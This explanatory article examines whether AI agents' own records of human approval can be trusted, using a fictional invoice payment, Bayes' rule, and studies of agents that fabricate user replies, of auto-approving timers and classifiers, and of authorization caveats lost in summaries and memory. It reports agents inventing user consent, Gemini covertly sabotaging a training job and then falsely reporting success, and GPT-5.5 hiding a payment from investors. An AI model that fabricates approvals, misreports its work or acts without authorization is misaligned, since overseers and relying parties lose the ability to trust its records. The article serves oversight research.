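# Trusting an AI agent's own record of the human approval it received

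## What an approval record is and what can be wrong with it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by editing files, sending email, placing orders or paying invoices. The people who run agents commonly let them do harmless things freely but require approval from a person, called the overseer, before they do anything costly or hard to undo. An approval record is any entry, message or file stating that the overseer approved an action.

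An overseer may give approval in a second or two at a screen, with nobody else watching. Weeks later, a relying party, such as a bank, an auditor, a court or another agent, may have to decide whether the approval happened, and may have only the record to go on. That record often comes from the same software that needed the permission. When others learn of an approval only from the agent's statement that the overseer gave it, the approval is relayed consent, and the relying party has to judge the agent's reliability as well as its statement.

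### How an agent asks, and who writes down the answer

The language model inside an agent produces text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries messages, runs the tools and prompts for permission. In Anthropic's development kit for agents built on its Claude models, the harness first checks a request against standing rules that allow or forbid certain actions. If no rule decides the request, the harness calls a function that the application's developer wrote and waits, indefinitely if necessary, for "allow" or "deny". The developer can also let the overseer approve the action with changes, or approve it and matching future requests without being asked again. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar cycle. The run stops at a pending approval and gives the application a saved state, the application approves or rejects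 the action, and the run resumes from that state, perhaps much later.

Neither design guarantees that a human being answers the approval request. OpenAI allows for approval by "a person or policy", and the sample program in its guide prints "Approval required" and approves the request on the next line, presumably as a stand-in for code that would ask someone. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, an agent that runs unattended, such as a nightly job, has nobody to ask unless its builders built in a way to ask.

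Any of four parties could record the overseer's answer. The agent can write it in a chat message, a report or a log file that it has permission to edit. The harness can log it. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent, can export an event for every permission decision, and Anthropic's documentation says each event is labeled with the source of the decision, such as a setting, an automatic script or the user. The overseer can send an email from their own account or sign the approval with their own key. A third party can also keep the record, such as the bank that executes the payment or an authorization server, which issues permissions and keeps its own list of them.

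Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, want the user, the agent and the outside service each to record their own behaviour under a shared identifier. They argue that an agent's record of itself is useful but cannot, alone, give a third party proof that nobody can later deny. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Hearsay*, however, the harness alone wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that allowed additions but not deletions, which the harness also wrote.

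Under the UK regulation *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2023), if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the payment provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown affected it. An EU directive already lets a payer consent through an intermediary, either the payee or a payment initiation service, as the European Banking Authority points out. But under the same directive, a provider's record that someone used a payment instrument does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment.

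### Five faults in one log entry

Suppose that an agent pays invoices for a small company and that M. Ruiz, in accounts, is its overseer. Money has left the company's account, and the agent's log contains one line about it:

> Payment of €4,800 to Norden Supplies approved by M. Ruiz, 14:02

The company and the payment are fictional. The line could be wrong in five ways and would look the same in each case.

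Possibly no one approved the payment. For example, Ruiz was at lunch and the request never reached a screen. The agent may have made up the answer, as coding agents have done when they wrote the user's reply themselves, or a standing rule may have let the payment through and the agent recorded a person as the approver. Careful labels help separate a rule's decision from a person's. Claude Code marks a decision as "config" when a rule or setting made it. Anthropic notes that the label does not show which rule applied, and that it also covers cases where the permission request failed. Earlier versions logged those failures as rejections by the user.

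Someone other than Ruiz may have approved, such as a colleague at Ruiz's unlocked computer or anyone in a team that shares one login. A log usually captures only a click under an account. In the shared channels of one product, Claude works under the organisation's identity rather than any member's, so Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who called on Claude there.

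Ruiz may have approved something different. Perhaps the screen showed €480, or the right sum going to Norden's old bank account, or only a request to "clear this month's invoices". According to UT Austin's slides, an approval must cover one exact effect and never a goal, because an agent given a goal works out the targets and values after the person has agreed. Logs often lack the detail needed to check what the person approved. By default, Claude Code's decision log omits the details of the action, and for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging outside tools into agents, it records the tool's name only as "mcp_tool". The log would show that a payment tool connected this way was accepted, but not the supplier or amount, unless an administrator had switched on detailed logging.

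The agent may have used an old approval twice. Ruiz approved €4,800 for Norden in October, and the agent relied on that approval again in November. The entry gives an hour but no date. When Claude Code runs inside another program, its log uses the same label for a user's approval and for later requests covered by that approval. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells a shopping agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, and the shop's system accepts the order because the user granted the agent access weeks before. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records shows that the user approved the purchase.

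Finally, somebody may have changed the record later. The 14:02 line may originally have read "€480" or "rejected". Readers are poor at spotting such changes. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records of agents' runs in one place each and gave them to three language models and a human panel. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. The humans, by majority vote among three people, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones.

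### How far a record should move its reader

The Norden line can be fallible and still be worth something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount:

odds after = odds before × P(record | approval) / P(record | no approval)

"Approval" here means only that Ruiz approved this payment for this one use. Odds of 9 to 1 mean nine approved payments for every unapproved one. The fraction is the share of approved payments that leave such a line in the log, divided by the share of unapproved payments that do. All five faults contribute to the second share.

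Suppose, for illustration, that Ruiz approved nine in ten of the company's payments. Before anyone opens the log, the odds that a given payment was approved are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the line appears after 99% of approved payments and 33% of unapproved ones, the fraction is 99/33, or 3, and the odds become 27 to 1, about 96%. If the line appears after only 0.99% of unapproved payments, the fraction is 100 and the odds become 900 to 1, about 99.9%. If the agent writes "approved" whether or not Ruiz approved the payment, the fraction is 1 and the record adds nothing.

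| Line appears after approved payments | Line appears after unapproved payments | Fraction | Probability of approval, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 33% | 3 | about 96% | 75% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 100 | about 99.9% | about 99% |

The last column matters because people mostly open the log when something has gone wrong. Once Ruiz denies approving the payment, 90% is no longer a sensible starting point, and even with a record that looked adequate in routine use, there is a one in four chance that nobody approved it.

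Further records multiply the odds again only if they can go wrong independently. Two independent records that each multiply the odds by 3 would raise them from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. If the second merely copies the first, the odds stay at 27 to 1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) likewise counts two AI auditors that confirm each other as one opinion if they run on the same underlying model. Reading the log carefully also adds little. On the figures from *Hearsay*, the most restrained model passes 51% of altered records and 95% of clean ones, so a pass from it only about halves the odds of tampering.

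*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a stricter result. If only the agent and the team that runs it record approvals, their records can be identical whether Ruiz approved the payment or nobody did. Any rule that reads only those records must then give the same verdict in both cases. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported", because that verdict would be wrong if nobody had approved the payment. This result concerns certainty, so it is compatible with the formula, and a relying party with good reason to think the agent honest can still raise the odds that the approval happened. But that reason has to come from outside the log, since the log alone cannot show how often the line appears without an approval.

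### Four questions to ask of any approval record

A relying party will seldom have real percentages to put into the formula. These questions are a way of judging them roughly:

1. Who writes the record?
2. What does the writer stand to gain?
3. What exactly does the record bind the approval to?
4. Who can check the record without trusting the writer?

The Norden line does badly on all of them. The agent wrote it and could not finish its task without the approval, and the company that runs the agent may owe somebody money if the approval is missing. The line ties Ruiz's approval to an amount, a name and a time of day, but not to a date, invoice number or bank account. Nobody can check it against anything else. Dai and colleagues call a record that rests only on its writer's word "hearsay", the legal term for an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true. They call a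 record "evidentiary" if someone who was not there can check it without trusting its writer.

Four technical devices turn up again and again in attempts to do better.

A digest is a short string that a computer calculates from data, such as a full payment order with its amount, account number and date. Changing one digit of the order changes the digest, so if Ruiz approves the digest, the approval applies only to that order. Engineers call this binding. But false data can also have a valid digest. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a chain of digests over its own log, then made it omit or invent entries as it wrote the log. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

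A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If Ruiz's key signs the digest of the order, a bank can verify the signature without trusting the agent, so long as the agent has no access to the key. It also matters what the signature covers. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed design for authenticating AI agents to the services they use, each signed message names the action being authorised. One mark in the message means that the agent is acting within a standing mandate, and a separate mark means that a human approved this specific action.

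A single-use random number, or nonce, guards against reuse of an old approval, such as one from October presented again in November. The paying system marks the number in the approval as used the first time and rejects any later attempt with the same number. The code in UT Austin's slides also makes the approval expire after fifteen minutes and compares the digest again before the action runs.

Out-of-band confirmation means asking the overseer through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer on. The bank might send the question straight to Ruiz's phone. Auth0, an identity service, describes a scheme in which the agent's server requests an approval, Auth0 itself prompts the user, and the agent receives the token it needs to act only if the user says yes.

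### A true record of a careless approval

Suppose Ruiz did approve the payment at 14:02, for the right sum and the right account, without reading the request. The Norden line is then true, but it doesn't show that the approval was wise, and the evidence on how people answer such requests is discouraging. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. A log entry stating that one of the other 910 had approved the command would still have been accurate.

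The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which became the default on several of its plans in August 2026. Still, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline that is hard to dismiss. An organisation that demands a separate click for every action will collect more approval records, but people are likely to put less thought into each approval. Zhao accepts that no record shows what the approver understood, and recommends that a person approve a clearly limited batch of actions through an authorization server instead of confirming each one in the agent's own interface.

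## Coding agents that supplied the user's "yes" themselves

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article he was drafting and name its five worst typos or errors. Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that the agent found five real ones, then wrote a reply as if it came from him: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

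Dwyer had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, and the agent had written the only "yes" in the conversation. It then corrected the errors and republished the article, and no real harm resulted. But if an agent in that state had also kept a log of approvals, it would presumably have listed Dwyer as the approver.

The same thing happened when Dwyer had the agent look for cheap flights. It didn't finish the search, asked whether it should run the missing routes again, and then replied as Dwyer that this was enough. The invented reply thanked the agent for its work and added that Dwyer would check the Paris route himself, so natural detail in a message doesn't show that a person wrote it.

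*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) collects cases from other people. One user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down a costly AI processor, and then attributed it to the user. Another agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning should it save its changes to the project's history, and took its own question as approval.

Edward James Young reported the fault in unattended sessions in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026). He and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, the agent sometimes sent itself a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs. They saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

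Someone who replied to Young had encountered the fault in late March. The agent had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of standing instructions. When a notice arrived that a background task had finished, the agent wrote "Yes, please commit" and specified a change to the instructions. The user interrupted, objecting that they hadn't typed that. The agent agreed that the message "wasn't yours" and said it had changed nothing.

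One agent insisted that the user had spoken, and another backed down. Neither answer is good evidence, because Dwyer's agent was rereading the conversation that had misled it, and the other had just heard the correct answer from the user. A relying party who asks the agent weeks later whether Ruiz approved the Norden payment would get no better evidence.

These reports establish that an agent can write "approved" when nobody approved, but none of them gives the rate at which this happens, which Bayes' rule requires. They come from people who noticed the fault, and Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months. An agent working overnight could invent an instruction that nobody ever reads, while a striking screenshot can reach thousands of people.

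### How a model comes to write the user's part

A model receives a whole conversation as one stream of text, in which software inserts special markers between messages and labels each speaker's role, such as user, assistant or tool. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could identify the speaker of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker. But when they put misleading cues into conversations and asked models who had sent a given message, the models often got it wrong. The models were relying partly on style and meaning, so a short instruction looked like a user's message and a block of structured data looked like a tool's output.

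A case like Dwyer's requires two errors. First, the model writes the user's part. Language models learn by predicting all kinds of text, including users' messages, and after "Shall I commit this progress?" a yes is a very likely continuation. Role markers normally keep a chat model to its own side of the conversation, as a commenter on Young's post explained, but evidently they sometimes fail. Second, the model reads the invented reply back and takes it for the user's, perhaps because "Please deploy" sounds like a person giving an order. Edelman and colleagues focused mainly on outsiders' text that passes for a user's, so it is plausible but not established that their finding applies to text the model wrote itself.

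In the Norden payment example, this would mean that the agent asks Ruiz whether to pay the €4,800 while Ruiz is at lunch. When a notice arrives that another task has finished, the agent writes "Yes, go ahead" itself and logs the approval at 14:02. Nothing in the log entry would be a lie in the ordinary sense.

Another commenter on Young's post suggested a less innocent explanation. A model that can invent a user who says skipping a test is fine could avoid having to choose between obeying its instructions and cheating on the task. The known cases fit this explanation well, since the invented replies let the agent publish, commit, or stop work on a search it had failed to complete. They also fit the more innocent explanation, because real users mostly say yes to such questions.

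Someone who reads the conversation later may not notice that the agent made up the user's approval. *Section 7*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test in which models wrote fake user messages and then tried to tell fake conversations from real ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, and the small Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing. The fake messages Mythos Preview wrote included natural typos, long file paths and short, unexplained commands.

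### The harness or the model

Dwyer first blamed the harness, Claude Code. He supposed that it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the agent was so sure that he had written them. He later added an update that weakened this theory, because people had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Several of the reports came from very long conversations, close to the limit of what the model can take in.

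A complaint from May 2026 on the forum of Cursor, a rival coding tool with its own harness, also suggests that the problem comes from the model. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user running Opus 4.7 describes invented user messages in the agent's conversation, including one in Chinese that meant "I choose B". A labelling fault confined to Claude Code could not have caused these messages, and it does not easily explain Young's cases, where the message text itself contained the word "Human:".

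Still, Anthropic's release notes describe two faults in the harness itself. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other programs as keyboard input. Such messages "can no longer approve a pending action" in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts. In July Anthropic changed the notices about finished background tasks to state that no human input has occurred. According to the release note, the change was meant to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The company's notes contain no more direct reply to Dwyer and Young.

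The June fix is stronger than the July one because it changed how the software classifies a message, regardless of how the model interprets it. The July fix adds a sentence for the model to read, and a model that has already misread the conversation may misread that sentence too. The problem may have arisen partly because harnesses couldn't label their own notices as "system" entries in the middle of a conversation with earlier Claude models. LiteLLM's *bedrock invoke prompt caching incident* notes that Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was the first Claude model to accept such entries.

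*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of 58 Claude Code releases between May and July, finds the same principle applied elsewhere. A message passed from one session to another no longer carries the user's permission, and a parent agent can assign work to a child agent but can't approve that agent's actions in a human's place. The July release also added a rule for auto mode that blocks tampering with the files where Claude Code stores its conversations.

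These changes will not have ended the problem, since the models still invent missing information. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) cites a user's bug report in which Opus 4.8 ran several tools at once, some were cut short, and the model invented both the missing output and a user instruction. The page's author sells a handbook on such failures, but the bug report's title describes the same failure.

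### Answers from a planning tool, a timer or a classifier

In the cases so far, the model wrote the "yes". Sometimes the software around the model writes it instead, and then even a log that the agent never touched can be wrong.

Many coding tools have a planning mode, in which the agent must present a plan and wait for the user to accept it. Cursor's staff confirmed in a forum thread, *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, that their planning mode was skipping the wait. They were more troubled that the agent claimed the user had written "Implement the plan as specified…", when the user had not. *Claude Code Bug Let Planning Tool Execute Destructive Code Changes Without Consent* describes a similar case, in which the planning tool itself reportedly returned a message stating that the user had given approval, and the agent then made destructive changes. The article is a second-hand account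 of one user's bug report to Anthropic, so it deserves little weight.

The timer case is better documented. *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, published by nocode.tech, reports that the version of Claude Code Anthropic released on 1 July 2026 stopped waiting for answers to the agent's questions after sixty seconds, and showed a countdown only for the last twenty. If a user had answered part of a question and walked away, the software submitted that part and left the model to guess the rest. The release notes didn't mention the change, and hundreds of users backed a complaint about it. Anthropic reversed it about two days later and confirmed in its own note that it had changed the question dialogs "to no longer auto-continue by default", leaving the timer as an option.

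The article's headline overstates what happened. The timer applied to questions such as "A or B?" and never to permission prompts or plan approvals. The model also received a truthful message that nobody had responded and that the user might be away, so a log that preserved this message would have been accurate. The problem was worst for people who had turned off permission prompts, because the agent's questions were their last chance to step in.

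Other timers leave a worse record. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* found that when Claude Code's optional timer runs out, the software adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog. Suppose the agent asks Ruiz whether to pay Norden now or on Friday, with "now" already selected. If Ruiz doesn't come back in time, "now" becomes the answer. Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (2026) describes an optional timer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that can also settle a question without the user.

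*AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user's report about Cursor, says that the software sometimes skips a question by itself after anywhere from 44 seconds to about three hours. The text it returns is byte-for-byte identical to the text produced when a person chooses to skip, and agents tend to treat it as consent. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the text doesn't change the odds that a person, rather than the software, skipped the question.

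Until November 2026, in one of Anthropic's cloud products, a customer's script could replace the user's real answer to a question, or the plan the user saw, before the model read it. Anthropic (2026) then changed the product so that the model reads the originals.

"Approved" may also mean that another model approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the messages labelled as the user's came from the user. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's "user" is the first agent. Anthropic therefore has the classifier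 check the task at the handoff, before it can be mistaken for a human request.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but this is the error that would matter for Norden. Ruiz might say something approving about invoices, and the classifier might wrongly apply it to this one. If the log then read "approved by M. Ruiz", it would also list the wrong approver.

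### Mistaken records and knowingly false ones

Nothing suggests that Dwyer's agent knew it was wrong. Other models have written records that their own reasoning contradicted, at least in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a project involving Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional workplaces and looked for serious misconduct. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to run a training job it had objected to. It secretly replaced the job's key data with zeros so that the job would run but achieve nothing. In its written reasoning, it considered mentioning the zeros in its summary and decided against it. It then reported in the summary that the job had completed successfully.

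Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. These counts don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini and one other model. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. When the project's leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved data, Gemini admitted that it had not. Dwyer also asked his agent a direct question, but got a false answer. Questioning can expose a fact that an agent has concealed, but it is much less effective when the agent is sincerely mistaken about who said what. Better labels might prevent that mistake, but they would not stop an agent from writing a log entry it has reason to know is false.

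In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. At his request, the model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not cleared. It also drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and replaced the payment in the list of assets with a vague reserve. But when Marcus asked it to rewrite the minutes of a December board meeting to imply that the board had approved the payment, GPT-5.5 refused.

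The model refused to invent an approval after going along with everything else, which is mildly encouraging. But this was one conversation, and by then the model had already removed the payment from the list, so an investor reading that file would have had no reason to ask for the minutes. The next model may also behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Overstepping is different from forging an approval, but it leaves more actions in the record that nobody approved.

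## An experiment on approval claims passed from agent to agent

A record can become false without anyone inventing an answer. Suppose one agent notes that Ruiz has reportedly approved €4,800 for Norden Supplies, but that nobody has verified this. A second agent summarizes the note, a third stores the summary in memory, and a fourth reads it when deciding whether to release the payment. If the warning is lost along the way, the fourth agent sees only an approval. Lawyers call a report of someone else's report hearsay within hearsay. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much difference the missing warning makes.

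### One claim in four versions

Hu wrote 40 actions that would be proper with real authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard or approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Hu also included 16 harmless actions, such as moving an optional meeting, to test whether a cautious reviewer would block routine work too. Hu left out obviously harmful actions because a capable model would refuse them whatever the note contained.

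Each action came with a note in one of four versions. The first included no claim about authorization. The second included a planning agent's claim that the action was authorized and labeled the claim unverified. The third included the same claim without the label or the mention of the planning agent, and the fourth labeled the claim verified.

Eleven models reviewed the actions, under an instruction to judge whether each was safe and authorized. Nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the number in most of their names). For these, Hu recorded the probability that the model gave to "approve" rather than "refuse". The other two ran on their providers' servers, and Hu counted how often they approved in five attempts. These are the average approval rates for the 40 risky actions on six of the eleven:

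| Reviewing model | No claim | Claim labeled unverified | Claim without a label | Claim labeled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The label affected the decisions of the first four models and Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, they approved the claim almost as often as one labeled verified. Suppose a relying party takes Llama's approval as evidence that someone had verified the claim. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is Llama's approval rate for verified claims divided by its rate for unverified ones. With the label, the ratio is 61/5, or about 12. Without it, the ratio is 61/60, so the approval provides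 almost no evidence of verification.

Losing the label made little difference to Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but only because they approved nearly every action that came with a claim. The label also cut Llama's approval of the harmless actions from 70% to 40%, so part of its effect was to make the model refuse more often in general.

### How summaries and memory lose the label

Hu then had five small models summarize labeled claims, and had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judge 60 of the summaries. The label's meaning was missing from 10 to 13% of them. Nearly all of these came from the smallest summarizer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which dropped the meaning in five to seven of its twelve summaries.

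The results were much worse when five models compressed claims into memory notes for later use. Between 36% and 90% of the notes lost the label's meaning, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, although it had kept the meaning in all twelve of its summaries. A model that summarizes faithfully may therefore still write misleading memory notes.

Length is a likely reason. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied handoffs containing private facts and limits on who could see them. On a scale where 1 means every limit survived word for word, summaries with no length cap scored about 0.80 and summaries capped at 25 words scored about 0.57. The facts needed for the task survived almost completely in both. An agent writing a short note about Norden has to include the supplier and the amount to get the payment made, but it can leave out the warning.

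In Hu's full test, one model summarized the note, another compressed it for memory and a third reviewed the action. Three different models served as the reviewer. With the label intact, they approved 0 to 5% of the actions that needed verification. After the note had been summarized and compressed, they approved 57 to 81%. They also stopped refusing harmless actions, which they had previously refused 47 to 100% of the time. A company that counted only complaints about blocked work would therefore have thought the system had improved.

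### A caveat that drifts away from its claim

When Hu replaced the summarizer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a better one, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. But the two reviewers in this test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, rates only about ten percentage points lower than before.

Hu's explanation is that the summaries kept the caveat's words but put them in the wrong place. In sample outputs, the summary stated the authorization as its main point and moved the caveat into a fragment at the end that no longer made clear what was unverified. In the Norden case, a note might report Ruiz's approval as fact and end with "check outstanding", which a reader could easily take to mean a check on the invoice or the bank transfer.

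Hu tested this by putting the same warning back into notes that had lost it, either at the end or right beside the claim. Qwen2.5-7B approved 99% of the actions with the warning at the end and 57% with it beside the claim. Llama's approval rate differed less, at 63% and 58%. The explanation is plausible but barely tested, since these figures come from four notes per reviewer.

There were only four because the chain had deleted the claim from the other eleven damaged notes. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when the note made no claim, so some of the extra approvals in the 57 to 81% result probably came from losing the claim rather than from mistaking an unverified claim for a verified one.

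Naming the source of a claim is much less effective than warning that the claim is unverified. In a separate check of the wording, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note only attributed the claim to the requester, compared with 16% when the note labeled it unverified.

### Telling the reviewer to be stricter

Hu tried to fix this in six of the open-weight models by instructing the reviewer to count authorization only if someone had verified it. This worked well on Qwen2.5-14B, which no longer approved more actions when the label was missing and still approved 99% of harmless requests that came with verified authorization. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of those requests, and Qwen2.5-7B approved 70%. Qwen2.5-1.5B became more sensitive to the missing label.

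An organization would have to test such an instruction on the exact model it uses, and test it again whenever it changes models. Even Qwen2.5-14B's good result has a weakness, because the reviewer was relying on the word "verified" in a note. Nobody in the experiment had verified anything, and any agent that can write the note can write that word.

### Verification status as a separate field

Hu recommends recording whether each claim has been verified in a data field separate from the prose, which the reviewer would read directly before approving the action. Hu did not build such a system, but did test what happens when a summarizer handles the field. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the verification status every time when it was in ordinary prose, but only 10% of the time when it was a field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it 20 to 25% of the time in prose and 85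 to 88% in JSON. Because summarizers can lose the status even when it has its own field, the field has to bypass them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found something similar with instructions to stop work until a condition was met. Handoffs that passed on the original data lost none of these instructions, while summaries that put a deadline first lost 28.3%.

Even if a field arrives intact, its reliability depends on who filled it in. If the agent that wants to pay Norden can set "verified" to "yes", the field is no better evidence of approval than the 14:02 log line. Zhao's argument about logs also applies here, because the agent could produce the same field whether or not Ruiz had approved.

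In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested structured memory that models maintain themselves. Seven models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.3, kept records of who in a fictional organization could do what, and updated them as new messages arrived. Two other models then acted on the records. They carried out 27.7% of the unauthorized requests, compared with 14.9% when the memory was free text. When a model wrote the structured records all at once from the full history, the rate was 0.8%, so repeated updating caused most of the failures with structured memory.

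When the structured records contained a false permission, the acting models followed it in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the records, the models did so in only 1 of 390 trials. The researchers also fed the agent's own activity log back into its memory. The models then created 171 permission records that cited only this log, compared with 4 in a comparison run. This raised the rate of unauthorized actions by less than three percentage points, but it shows how a record of what an agent did can directly become a record of what it is allowed to do.

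Wang and colleagues also found that a record helped only when its contents were correct. A field listing who could see a private fact prevented all leaks in 48 tests on each of their two main models. When the researchers put wrong entries in the field, the fact leaked in 44 of 48 tests, as many as with no field.

Fields work much better when ordinary software sets them from evidence that the agent can't alter. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models stored claims from a source that had no power to authorize the action. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases when the source wasn't mentioned. Naming the source in the text reduced this to 40.5%, while a correct separate label reduced it to 5.8% without reducing permitted actions.

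The researchers then automated the labelling. A model picked the message that supported each stored claim, and software set the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and permitted ones went from 139 to 140. Such a label would probably have caught Dwyer's "Please deploy" if the harness had recorded the message as the agent's own output. It would not have caught the Claude Code bug that treated automatic messages as keyboard input, because the harness itself misidentified the sender.

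Xu, Xiao and colleagues (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, 2026) propose a stricter version. The platform records a confirmation only when the user confirms something in the interface, and text claiming that the user confirmed has no effect. They acknowledge that this fails if the platform forges or mislabels an entry. For Norden, the payment software would set the field when Ruiz pressed "approve", and the agents could read it but not change it. The company could then rely less on its agents, but a bank would still have to trust the company's software unless the field also contained something only Ruiz could produce, such as a signature.

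### Larger models and ordinary rates

Most of Hu's reviewers were small models, and GPT-4o-mini is an old one. Hu also wrote the 56 actions by hand. On 250 unsafe actions from an outside test set, an unsupported claim of authorization raised the average approval rate from 53% to 74%, but the reviewers were again open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated the exact experiment on the strongest current models.

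Zhan and colleagues found similar losses in related tests on larger models. They combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination left out every claim of this kind. GPT-5.5 made the error in 5.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for Gemini, but GPT-5.5 also omitted most of the claims.

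Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave 600 office tasks to single agents and to teams of agents. In each task, the user required approval before certain actions, such as issuing a payment. Single agents took one of these actions without approval in 0.4% of tasks, and teams with supervisors did so in 11.7%. When the user's approval requirement was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time.

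In these tests, using a stronger model could make the loss of a user's limit harder to notice without preventing it. Teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the limit in 44.7% of runs, but those with supervisors took reserved actions in only 1.0%. The rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9% when Sol led a team of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers. Checking each action against the user's original request, stored outside the team, reduced unauthorized actions in every combination of models, with little loss of completed work. Rules passed down from agent to agent also stopped the unauthorized actions, but they blocked up to 54.5% of the steps required for the task.

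Hu started every test with an unverified claim, which real handoffs may seldom contain, so the results don't show that most handoffs contain a false approval. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked at summaries that agents wrote for themselves during simulated work, with nobody trying to mislead them, and found false statements of authorization in 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These are minimum figures, because the readers checked only summaries that a program had flagged.

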